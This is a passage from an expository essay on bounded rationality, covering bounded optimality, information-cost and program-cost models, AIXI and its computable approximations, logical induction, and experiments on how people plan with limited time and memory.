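For a larger test, Russell and Subramanian simulated 40 networks whose accuracy rose with running time along an assumed curve. Their algorithm chooses the list based on how the networks perform together. When arrival times are uniformly distributed, its running time is at most proportional to the cube of the number of networks. At about six letters a minute, where both approaches did best, the best list did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew when arrival times became less predictable. These simulated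 gains show why a collection of quick and slow methods can be better than the single best method.

### Learned shortcuts in the best program

A trained network is a learned shortcut, so the best program can include learned shortcuts when the designer has nothing else to choose from. A small addition to the example shows that it can include them even when an exact method is available. The machine now has a procedure that is always right but takes 12 seconds, as well as the fast network that is right 30% of the time.

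| Machine | Exact procedure alone | Best program | What the best program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.30 | fast network, then medium network |
| 4 times faster | 0.70 | 0.74 | fast network, then exact procedure |
| 100 times faster | 0.988 | 0.990 | fast network, then exact procedure |

On the original machine, the exact procedure never finishes before the next letter arrives, so the best program uses only shortcuts. On a machine four times faster, the exact procedure is the better part of the program, but the fast network still answers letters that leave too little time. As the machine gets faster, the value that shortcuts add to the exact procedure falls from 0.30 for the fast and medium networks together to 0.04 and then less than 0.002 for the fast network. The compute-shortfall explanation predicts this decline when the data, goal and methods are held fixed, as they are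 here.

The designer must also obtain good networks. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned network is within ε of the best network with the same running time, and each estimate of its accuracy is within δ of the truth, the resulting program will, with high probability, fall short of the best one by at most ε + 2δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, for instance, the shortfall is at most 0.04. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the permitted errors shrink, at least for some kinds of rules. But a designer with too few examples cannot make these errors small by using a faster machine.

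Because the exact best program depends on details of the machine, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is some constant k such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′ and every sufficiently large n. Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is a program's worst result at that complexity, and kM is the same machine running k times faster. In other words, a fixed increase in speed must be enough to make up for the program's shortcomings. Exhaustive search usually fails this test when a good heuristic exists, because the speed it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

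One program can meet this standard for a whole family of deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best programs for two, four and eight seconds. In the example with the original three networks, it runs nothing, then the fast network twice, then the slow one. A machine four times faster finishes all of this in 2.75 seconds. At every moment, the program's answer on the faster machine is at least as good as that of the best list on the original machine, which has only the fast network's answer until seven seconds.

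Bounded optimality thus derives the use of heuristics from the machine's speed and the demands of the environment, without a separate penalty for thinking. It derives the heuristics themselves only if the designer can search a set of programs that contains them. In the mail example, the calculation determines which networks to run and in what order, but it starts from networks whose speed and accuracy the designer already knows.

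### A price on information

Ortega and colleagues measure the cost of thinking by how far it changes the agent's choice. Before thinking, the agent has a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x, which may reflect habit or past experience. After thinking, the probability is P(x). The best P maximizes

F(P) = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the information cost, which is zero if P equals Q and rises as P moves away from Q. The larger α is, the less the information cost counts against expected utility. The solution multiplies each option's original probability by e^(αU(x)) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

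Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 8, and the agent starts with no preference between them. If α is 0.5, it chooses A 73% of the time. Its expected utility is 9.46 and its information cost is 0.22, which leaves 9.24. Choosing A every time would raise the expected utility to 10 but also raise the information cost to 1.39, leaving 8.61. If the agent had started with a habit of choosing B 90% of the time, thinking would raise its probability of choosing A only from 10% to 23%. With a much higher α, it would choose A nearly always, whatever its habit.

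The logarithm comes from a model of random search. If one option in a thousand is good enough, an agent that samples at random needs a thousand tries on average. Ortega and colleagues assume that the cost depends only on how rare the target is, that rarer targets cost more, and that costs add up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Only a logarithm satisfies all three conditions. This treats time strangely, since a search that takes 1,000 tries costs only three times as much as one that takes 10, while an agent that loses a fixed amount every second would lose a hundred times as much.

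The theory also leads to an algorithm much like Simon's satisficing. The agent draws options at random from Q and accepts one with a probability that depends on its utility. In a simulation with a million options, the average utility rose with α, but each further improvement took more search. The number of options inspected depended on how common good ones were, so it would have been the same for a larger set with the same mix.

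Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress because their agent doesn't reason about the information cost. It only tries to maximize U, and it runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee. An observer can then describe the result as the best trade-off between utility and information cost.

Satisficing by random sampling follows from this theory if one accepts its model of search. The theory does not explain where habits and learned rules come from, because they enter through Q, which it takes as given. The formula guarantees that their influence fades as α grows. The theory therefore describes the choices an agent would make if the compute-shortfall explanation were true, but gives no independent evidence that a particular heuristic works for that reason.

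### A price on programs

Halpern and Pass let the agent choose a program and pay for running it. In their framework, the expected utility of program M is

EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, M's output, M's complexity)

where s is the state of the world and t is the input. Complexity can mean running time, memory, the length of the program or even the difficulty of thinking of it. The agent may also be uncertain how long a program takes or whether its answers are right. This requires states in which a prime number is not prime. Such states are impossible, but an agent that hasn't finished a calculation cannot rule them out.

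In one of their examples, an agent wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. A person without a computer would often pass. But only about 3.7% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if the number is drawn at random from that range, a program that always answers "not prime" has an expected payoff of about $925 and needs almost no computation. If primes and other numbers are equally likely, the same program has an expected payoff of zero, and passing is better.

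The agent has to choose its program before seeing the number. Otherwise the best program for any given number would be one that just prints the right answer, and finding that program would mean solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid the same difficulty by judging programs over a whole set of environments.

Halpern and Pass can also value a faster computer by comparing the best expected utility before and after the speed-up. Information can sometimes substitute for speed. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and its combination has 40 binary digits. An agent with time for 2²⁰ tries has about one chance in a million of opening it, worth about 95 cents. Learning the first 20 digits tells the agent nothing about the secret itself, but it leaves only 2²⁰ possible combinations, so the agent is certain to open the safe. A machine about a million times faster would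 also guarantee success, without the digits. A test of whether a heuristic compensates for missing compute must therefore keep this kind of information fixed as well.

The framework can reproduce some well-known biases. Suppose an agent receives a series of signals about a yes-or-no question, each right 70% of the time. It scores 1 for a correct answer, loses 0.03 for each signal it reads, and must decide in advance how many to read. Its expected score is 0.67 with one signal, 0.694 with three and 0.687 with five. It should read three and ignore the rest, so early evidence counts for more than late evidence. Without the deduction, it should read them all. Halpern and Pass similarly explain how two people with slightly different starting beliefs can end up further apart when given the same evidence, since each stops reading once confident enough.

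These results depend on costs that Halpern and Pass assume. They suggest, for example, that people stick with an existing health plan because comparing the alternatives takes effort. To explain why some people are even more likely to do so when they have more alternatives, they add a starting cost that rises with the number of alternatives. That may be right, but nobody had measured the cost independently. Halpern and Pass deliberately leave the complexity function open, and Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, call for work on appropriate cost models. They also note that it is easy to make an agent choose a program with a particular number of internal states by setting a suitable cost for states. A framework this flexible can show that a heuristic is consistent with costly thinking, but it can explain the heuristic only if someone establishes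 the costs by other means.

The regress also remains, because the agent must know how likely each program is to succeed. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating these probabilities takes computation. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), they suggest counting that computation too, along with the computation needed to come up with alternatives, as when a chess player looks for interesting lines.

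Halpern and colleagues also discuss models that limit the agent's memory instead of penalizing its use. The economist Andrea Wilson studied an agent that receives signals about whether the world is in a good or a bad state and must make a decision at an unpredictable time. With unlimited memory, the agent should keep count of every signal. Wilson proved that if the agent has only a fixed number of internal states and expects many signals before the decision, it does best by ignoring all but the strongest signal for each possibility, so the heuristic follows from the memory limit without a penalty chosen to produce it.

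Halpern and colleagues extended this to a world that occasionally changes. The agent can play safe and get nothing, or take a risk that pays 1 when the world is good and loses 1 when it is bad. It receives signals only while taking the risk. An agent that always knew whether the world was good or bad could average at most 0.5. In their example, a simple program that ignores the weaker signals averages more than 0.15 with two internal states and more than 0.4 with five. They prove that such programs approach the best possible average as the number of internal states grows, if the world changes rarely enough.

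## AIXI and its bounded successors

The compute-shortfall explanation predicts that heuristics would lose their value if an agent could think without using time or memory. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described such an agent, called AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI has unlimited compute but does not know what kind of world it is in.

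An agent with unlimited compute would still need an exact definition of the problem to solve. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited compute would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driver's problem exactly. He proposes AIXI as a definition that covers both.

### Every computable world, weighted by simplicity

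AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every possible policy p, which specifies an action for each course events might take, and follows the one that maximizes

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

Here q is a program that simulates an environment, turning actions into observations and rewards. The sum runs over all programs that would have produced exactly what the agent has experienced so far. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves q's weight. V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect in q from now until a chosen horizon.

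Suppose only two programs fit the agent's experience, one of 10 bits and one of 13. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times the weight. Policy A would earn 5 in the shorter program's world and nothing in the longer one's, while policy B would earn 4 in the first and 20 in the second. A scores 8 × 5 = 40 and B scores 8 × 4 + 20 = 52, so AIXI follows B. If a later observation rules out the longer program, only the shorter one will count. AIXI's actual sum covers infinitely many programs but works the same way.

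The weights are AIXI's prior, the probabilities it gives to environments before it has any experience. Hutter calls the prior universal because it gives some weight to every computable environment. AIXI plans all the way to the horizon, so it needs no evaluation function. It also doesn't need pruning, stopping rules or a learned policy. Nor does it need a rule for when to explore, because V already includes whatever a policy later gains from what it learns.

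The horizon is still a choice, and a longer one is not always better. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four of rest would give it only 72 days of holiday. But with an infinite horizon, another day of work always makes the next holiday longer, so the agent works forever and never gets any reward.

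### Why no computer can run AIXI

An enormous computer could work out perfect chess play, but no computer can fully carry out AIXI's calculation. AIXI considers infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing the next observation. No general method can identify all of these, so a computer that waits for an answer may wait forever. It can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and according to Hutter its choice will eventually match AIXI's, but it can never verify that it has reached that point.

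AIXI also has to be separate from the world it models. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, note that theories like AIXI require the agent to be larger than its environment. A real agent's computer is part of the world it has to model, and adding hardware doesn't remove the difficulty because the new hardware is also part of that world.

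### A prior that experience cannot correct

The length of a program depends on the programming language or, in theoretical terms, on the universal Turing machine that runs it. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. This is because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

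Their main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever of a slot machine, there is a possible world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. In some programming languages, the program for this world is very short, so a prior based on such a language gives the world a high weight.

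Suppose the punishing world has 99% of the weight and the usual mixture of worlds has 1%. The left lever gives a reward of 0.1 per pull, and the right lever would give 0.9. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so AIXI expects no more than 0.01 per pull from switching and stays with the left lever. Its experience never changes the weights, because the punishing world and the mixture predict the same results while it pulls left. It would try the right lever only if it expected the left lever to yield less than about 0.01 per pull.

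With a prior like this, AIXI can predict a sequence of bits less accurately than random guessing. The original proofs that AIXI is optimal offer little reassurance. One showed that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy, because for any policy, some environment gives that policy high reward and its rivals low reward.

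These priors are contrived, and the proofs don't show that an ordinary programming language would produce one. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but report that an attempt to define a natural programming language for the purpose failed. Requiring that programs translate easily between the chosen language and a reference language only raises the same question about the reference language. In the lever example, programs in the reference language need only about seven extra bits to run on the bad machine.

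AIXI's prior favors some possibilities before the agent has checked them, as heuristics do, but it is not a heuristic in the sense used here because it does not replace a calculation that AIXI lacks the time to finish. Unlimited compute makes advice about which chess moves to examine worthless to AIXI, but a good prior over which world it is in is no less valuable, since it could keep AIXI from pulling the wrong lever forever.

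Extra exploration can overcome a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. But exploration can be disastrous. Hutter describes two worlds where one first action leads permanently to heaven and another to hell, but which action does which is swapped between the worlds, so no agent can do well in both. Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent, BayesExp, eventually does well on average whatever its prior, but only by taking actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If it falls into a trap where every action is equally bad, it counts as acting optimally from then on because no other action would be better.

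### AIXItl: search among programs

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits programs to length l and to time t per step. These programs are candidate policies, not environments, and each outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward.

At each step, AIXItl runs a set of programs for up to t units of time each and takes the action with the highest estimated reward. A program that always output a huge estimate would win every time, so AIXItl first searches for programs that provably do not overestimate. It generates every string of bits up to a chosen length, checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program's estimates never exceed its true expected reward under AIXI's prior, and keeps the programs that pass. It then discards those longer than l.

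A candidate has only t units of time to choose an action, so a good candidate for chess would need a heuristic such as an evaluation function. Hutter first considered a simpler design that would match any brute-force chess player with a given time limit, but he called it practically useless because brute-force players are very weak.

The proof search happens once and takes time proportional to n² × 2ⁿ for proofs of n bits. Each step then takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ, where l is the maximum length of a program in bits and t is the maximum number of operations it may use per step. If l is 100, about the number of bits in 12 characters of text, and t is a million, one step takes about 10³⁶ operations. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 40 billion years to choose an action. The proof search would take far longer, because the proofs must be much longer than the programs.

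Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program that fits its time and length limits and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its future reward. He ranks programs by these reward estimates, so the guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well but can't justify a high estimate in time. It also excludes good programs that lack a short proof. A program may also have to take over halfway through another's plan, which Hutter compares to continuing someone else's chess game.

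In the example, AIXItl uses 10³⁶ operations to match programs that use only a million. Bounded optimality would require AIXItl to be the best use of those 10³⁶ operations, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike also constructs a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

### A version that runs

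Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published a practical approximation of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). To make it practical, they gave up AIXI's full set of environments and its exhaustive planning. The resulting program learned small games, such as tic-tac-toe and a version of Pac-Man with a limited view, without being given the rules.

The agent considers only models that predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits. One model might use just the last bit, while another also uses earlier bits if the last bit was a 1. With up to five bits of context, there are 458,330 such patterns of dependence. A method called context tree weighting averages over all of them, giving simpler ones more weight, but updates only six nodes in a shared tree for each new bit.

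The agent plans with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. If it has four actions and can receive 16 combinations of observation and reward, there are 64⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible futures over eight steps. The agent samples only some of them. When a sample reaches a new situation, the agent completes it with a rollout, choosing random actions up to the horizon and using the model to generate the results. Rollouts estimate the value of the new situation, as AlphaZero's value output does.

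A shortage of compute explains the sampling and the rollouts well, since with enough samples the plan approaches the best one according to the model. Restricting the models also saves compute, but more sampling cannot undo its effects. If a clue came earlier than the models' context covers, the agent will plan as if it had never received it. A longer context would help only if the agent also had enough experience to learn how to use the extra bits.

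### Prices for unproved statements

AIXI is based on an ideal calculation, and AIXItl is a reduced version of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) starts instead with a reasoner that has not finished its calculations. The theory assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

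A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.2 over a long series of distant decimal digits. A trader could keep selling shares at 0.2 and, if sevens are as common as they seem to be, pay out 1 on only a tenth of them, gaining 0.1 a share on average. The price must therefore settle near 0.1, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

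Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to compute such prices by adding traders gradually, limiting their budgets and finding prices at which their combined trades cannot profit. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, but it shows that an agent can have sensible probabilities without knowing all of mathematics, which Savage's theory seemed to require.

Choosing actions is harder than assigning probabilities. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, considered maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities. The agent would then need probabilities for the outcomes of actions it does not take. If it never takes an action, it gets no results to check those probabilities against. It could occasionally choose at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think a theory of rationality should require that.

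### Rules that bid for control

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent only by the rewards of the actions it takes. In their theory, a hypothesis is a rule that recommends an action in each decision and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also estimates its own reward, and in the long run its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further short of the total promised.

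An auction among hypotheses can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so a hypothesis that has lost its money can eventually compete again.

Suppose a courier has 20 stops to make each day, which can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The reward is the share of parcels that arrive on time. One rule, to go to the nearest remaining stop, takes only 210 comparisons. It predicts a reward of 0.6 and achieves 0.7. Another rule, to visit the most urgent stop first, predicts 0.9 but achieves 0.3. A third, to keep the courier's old route, predicts 0.5 and achieves 0.5. Each rule starts with 1 unit of money and receives an allowance of 0.1/n on day n.

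| Day | Bid, urgent first | Bid, nearest first | Bid, old route | Rule in control | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.500 | urgent first | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 | nearest first | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.608 | 0.600 | 0.500 | urgent first | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.500 | nearest first | 0.7 |
| 92 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.500 | urgent first | 0.3 |

The urgent-first rule loses most of its money on the first day. It saves enough of its allowance to win again on days 5 and 92, but then not until about day 1,840. The nearest-first rule is in control on all the other days and makes a profit of 0.1 each time it wins. The average reward over the first 1,000 days is 0.699.

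The auction needed only a promise and a record of results. It did not require calculating the expected utility of going to the nearest stop (an average over all the days the courier might face) or finding the best of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. If another hypothesis recommended the same route and promised 0.65, it would outbid the original and still make a profit, while one that promised 0.75 would lose money. Competition therefore pushes the winning promise toward 0.7, the reward the rule delivers.

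The same method handles bets like Savage's on a remote digit of π. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if their agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take the bet when the payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is above 0.5.

Their agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers, because it can add new ones arbitrarily slowly. AIXItl runs all its candidates at every step and requires a proof for each, whereas here a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. The agent needs the extra time to keep hypotheses from predicting its choice. A hypothesis that could do everything the agent does in the same time could compute that choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test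 it.

### Demski on learning to decide

The LessWrong page *Bounded Rationality*, which Demski helped edit, describes the subject's aim as explaining why an approach is in some sense the best a bounded agent can do. In the theory he developed with Oesterheld and Conitzer, "best" has a modest meaning. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can show how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, so they ask only that the agent learn to decide well over a long series of problems. The agent learns from its own results instead of relying on a designer to make the difficult choice, as in bounded optimality.

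The strongest objection is that the guarantees apply only in the limit. An agent can meet every condition and still decide badly for its first million choices, which may be more than a real agent ever makes. The theory also considers only the reward for the present decision. If a rule promises a reward of 0.9 and its first test destroys the courier's van, the auction counts only that day's loss, although the damage affects every later day. AIXI with a good prior might have foreseen this, because it plans ahead.

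The philosopher John Pollock argues instead, in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, that a realistic agent should use expected values to evaluate plans but cannot aim to find an optimal one.

### King on actions and policies

The Bellman equation, the rule for working backward through a decision tree, implies that the best policy chooses the best action in every situation. In his post *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* (2025), Christopher King argues that this fails when computation is limited, so only an agent's whole policy can be called rational, not its individual actions.

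King's example uses SHA-3, a function that scrambles data and is very hard to reverse. An agent sees 512 scrambled bits and must guess how often the letter e appears in the original string, written in hexadecimal. For the string in King's post, the right answer is 10. King gives the sensible guess as 32, but it should be 8, because 512 bits make 128 hexadecimal digits and one in 16 should be an e. This error does not affect the argument. Some program has the answer 10 stored for this string, but no program can store the answers for more than a tiny share of all possible strings. The best policy therefore almost certainly guesses 8, even though 10 is the best action here.

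A reader objected that different strings can have the same scrambled form, so "the original" is not well defined. King accepted this and suggested using a random one-to-one function instead.

A more serious objection is that the Bellman equation still works if the description of a situation includes what the agent has computed so far. Hay and colleagues describe thinking as a decision process of this kind. An agent that has not unscrambled the string is then in a different situation from one that has, and for the first agent 8 is the best guess. By this standard, a single action can be rational given what the agent has computed.

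The objection doesn't cover limits on the program itself. Suppose a program must handle two equally likely questions but has room to store only one answer. The best program for either question alone would store the answer to that question. But when the program faces both, whether it should store the first answer depends on what it would lose on the second question, so the two choices can't be judged separately. King's conclusion holds in this example and for the best program on a machine with limited memory.

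Even when a bounded agent satisfies some version of the equation, we may be able to infer little about how rational it is. *Dynamic programming and behavioral rules* extends the equation to agents that optimize only approximately, and proves that every behavioral rule is a solution to infinitely many problems of this kind.

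## How people plan with limited time and memory

If every behavioral rule solves infinitely many problems, psychologists cannot explain a person's rule of thumb just by finding a problem it solves. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) address a similar difficulty, that infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behavior. They also criticize psychologists for often attributing mistakes to "bounded rationality" without saying which limits they mean or how those limits affect thinking. Their method requires theorists to state the limits and work out the best way of thinking within them before checking what people do.

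### Resource-rational analysis

The theorist first describes the problem that the mind has to solve, then lists the mental operations available, such as recalling a fact or comparing two numbers, and the time and effort each one takes. The theorist then derives the strategy that best balances the quality of the result against the time and effort spent thinking, a standard known as resource rationality. Finally, the theorist compares this strategy with people's behavior and, if the two disagree, revises the assumptions and starts again.

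The best heuristic for a given situation is

h* = argmax over h in H of E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

H is the set of heuristics the person's brain can carry out, and u(result) is how good the resulting judgment or decision is. The cost term depends on t, the time the heuristic takes, on ρ, the mental resources it uses, and on λ, the value per unit of time of using those resources elsewhere. Each E is an average over what might happen, given the environment and what the person knows at the start.

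Suppose a diner can spend ten minutes reading the whole menu and get a meal worth 9 points, or spend one minute finding a dish that looks good and get a meal worth 7. If each minute subtracts 0.5 points, reading the whole menu yields 9 − 5 = 4 and the quick method yields 6.5. If each minute subtracts only 0.05, reading the whole menu is better, by 8.5 to 6.95. It is also better at the original 0.5 per minute if the meal matters three times as much, by 22 to 20.5. If people use heuristics because their computation is limited, they should therefore search more when each minute of thinking matters less or the decision matters more. Researchers can test this by varying those two conditions, without changing how fast people think.

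Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good heuristics for most decisions. They don't think people solve this equation in their heads. Rich and colleagues proved that finding good heuristics can be intractable, so people's heuristics probably fall short of the best ones, as Lieder and Griffiths also expect. They also give a version of the equation for a person who knows the environment only from limited experience. A heuristic may be best in that version because the person lacks information, which more thinking time would not supply.

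### Deriving rules for risky choices

Psychologists have mostly discovered heuristics by watching people and making informed guesses. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) instead derives them from a model in which each step of thinking carries a penalty. In the task, a player chooses one of six gambles, whose payoffs depend on which of four outcomes occurs. The player can see the probability of each outcome but must click to uncover any of the 24 payoffs, usually for a fee. Each click represents a computation in the model. A learning algorithm then searches for the policy that earns the most after fees, where the policy chooses clicks by their estimated value of computation.

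When clicks are free, the model usually uncovers nearly every payoff and compares the gambles' expected payoffs, which psychologists call the weighted additive strategy. When one outcome is much more probable than the others, the model often uses take-the-best, a heuristic that compares the gambles only on that outcome. The model also found two rules that psychologists had overlooked. With SAT-TTB, it checks payoffs only for the most probable outcome and stops at the first one that is high enough. With SAT-TTB+, it checks some or all of those payoffs, then checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles.

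A simplified example shows where SAT-TTB comes from. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 0.8 and every payoff is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100. If the best payoff uncovered so far for that outcome is t, looking at the next gamble improves the expected result by

0.8 × (100 − t)² / 400

on average. If a click costs 5, the improvement equals the cost when t is 50, so the player should stop at the first payoff above 50, which a quarter of payoffs are. If a click costs 1.25, the threshold rises to 75 and only an eighth of payoffs pass. Doubling the stakes at the original fee makes the threshold about 129 out of 200, which about 18% of payoffs pass. The player should therefore search longer in both cases.

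Krueger and colleagues tested 2,368 people in 50 versions of the task, which varied in the stakes (two levels), the fee (five levels) and how much the outcomes' probabilities differed (five levels). Each person played 20 rounds.

| Change in the task | What the model does | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | clicks more, with less SAT-TTB and more SAT-TTB+ | the same |
| One outcome much more probable | clicks less, with more take-the-best | used more take-the-best, with no clear change in clicks |
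| Higher fee | clicks less, with more SAT-TTB | the same |
| No fee | usually uncovers nearly everything | often used SAT-TTB+ instead |

People adjusted their search in the directions we would expect if limited computation leads people to use heuristics. But each click revealed a payoff that people could not have worked out by thinking, so the fee limited their information as well as representing the effort of thought. The rounds without a fee are more informative because people could uncover every payoff just by clicking. They still left many covered, perhaps because reading and combining 24 numbers is hard work.

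People also fell well short of the model, making 3.80 fewer clicks per round and earning 57.1% as many points. *Beyond bounded rationality* (Lieder, 2018), using an earlier version of the method, had put human decisions at up to 88% of the resource-rational standard. Krueger and colleagues traced 63.0% of the shortfall in points to poor choices of strategy. More than half of that came from rounds in which people picked a gamble without looking at anything when they should have looked. They did this especially often when the outcomes had similar probabilities, the condition in which the model most often used SAT-TTB+, the most complicated of the new rules.

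### Which parts of a plan people inspect

A plan has several steps, unlike a choice between gambles. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, point out that researchers cannot observe planning directly and usually infer it from people's choices. The Mouselab-MDP task makes some of this planning visible. Players guide a cartoon spider along a three-step route through a web, where each stop is worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. The values are hidden until the player clicks on them, and each click causes a three-second delay.

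The researchers calculated the best way to plan if each click carries a fixed penalty, and compared it with 48 combinations of familiar heuristics, such as stopping at a good enough route, looking only a few steps ahead, and dropping a route once its total fell too low. The 95 players in the first experiment earned 0.92 points a round less than the best possible planner with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. On average, 81.5% of their clicks explored a route that looked at least as good as any other so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. Exploring the most promising route first is called best-first search, and it is close to the best policy in that environment.

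A second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large gains and losses were. When they were all at the first stop, the best policy was to check the first stop of every route. When they were all at the last stop, the best policy was to follow one route to its end before trying another. When they could be anywhere, the best policy was again best-first search. People changed their clicks to match. In a third experiment, 291 people could click on stops in any order, and those who knew that the largest values were at the ends of the routes tended to look there first.

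People planned in eight environments, including a road trip. In seven of them, the optimal model predicted their clicks better than any combination of heuristics did. This supports the compute-shortfall explanation, because the order of inspection matters only if looking at everything isn't worthwhile. However, people tended to inspect routes forward from the start more than the model did. When values were equally variable everywhere, 92.4% of their clicks followed this order, compared with 75.5% for the model. The habit did little harm there, and most people dropped it when looking at the ends of routes first had a clear advantage.

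### Plans that stop at a large loss

People kept using a different shortcut even when it cost them money. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 volunteers to move among six boxes using two keys. Each move gained 140 or 20 points, or lost either 20 points or a larger amount, which was 70, 100 or 140 points depending on the group. Players had to plan between two and eight moves, so they had up to 2⁸, or 256, sequences to consider.

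Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models to the choices. A model in which people always looked ahead to the end predicted 77% of them. Adding a chance that people stopped looking ahead at each step improved the fit, even after a penalty for the extra complexity, and so did adding a separate chance of stopping right after a large loss. The best model also included an attraction to boxes that had usually paid well, and predicted 91% of choices. Of the 46 people, 40 were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than at other points.

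Suppose a path loses 70 and then gains 140, and a player stops looking ahead at the loss 60% of the time, counting anything beyond it as zero. On average, the path seems to be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, so the player would choose a path worth nothing instead and miss a net gain of 70. Ordinary loss aversion would not have this effect, because people in the experiment weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as a gain of the same size, which would make the path worth −98 + 140 = 42.

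In the group with losses of 140, stopping at the loss never led to a worse result, because an equally good path always avoided the loss. Stopping hurt results in the group with losses of 100 and hurt them most in the group with losses of 70. Yet the tendency was about equally strong in all three groups. Huys and colleagues call it a Pavlovian reflex, a fixed response that persists whatever its consequences. With only about 15 people per group, they could have missed a moderate difference, but there was no sign that people stopped at the loss less often when doing so hurt their results more.

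The reflex to stop considering a path at a large loss saves thought. In one three-move problem, it removes nearly half the decision tree. It may therefore be a good general policy if large losses outside the laboratory seldom lead to larger gains, though the experiment did not test that. Limited computation could then explain why people have the reflex. This explanation also fits how people behaved when a large loss led to an even larger gain. They took the best path through the loss in a three-move problem, but avoided the same path when those three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, which required more planning. The harder problem need not have made people stop more readily, though, since Huys and colleagues show that fixed chances of stopping can also make people accept early losses and avoid later ones. The explanation also leaves open why the reflex stayed about as strong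 where it did the most harm to people's results.

Limited computation explains another mistake in the same experiment even less convincingly. From one box, people could move to box 1, which lost 20 points but opened the way to the large reward, or to box 3, which gained 20. With one move left, they could no longer reach the large reward, so box 3 was clearly better. People still chose box 1 about 40% of the time. Comparing two outcomes takes hardly any computation, so they were probably drawn to box 1 because it had turned out well in earlier rounds. These learned values are amortized computation, and here they interfered with an easy calculation.

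People can also stop searching partway and use learned values to estimate what follows, as a chess program does with its evaluation function. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model called plan-until-habit that works this way and reproduces some results from Huys and colleagues' task. Huys and colleagues had tried adding learned values to their own model at the points where people stopped searching, but this did not improve the model enough to justify the added complexity.

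### Planning depth and expertise

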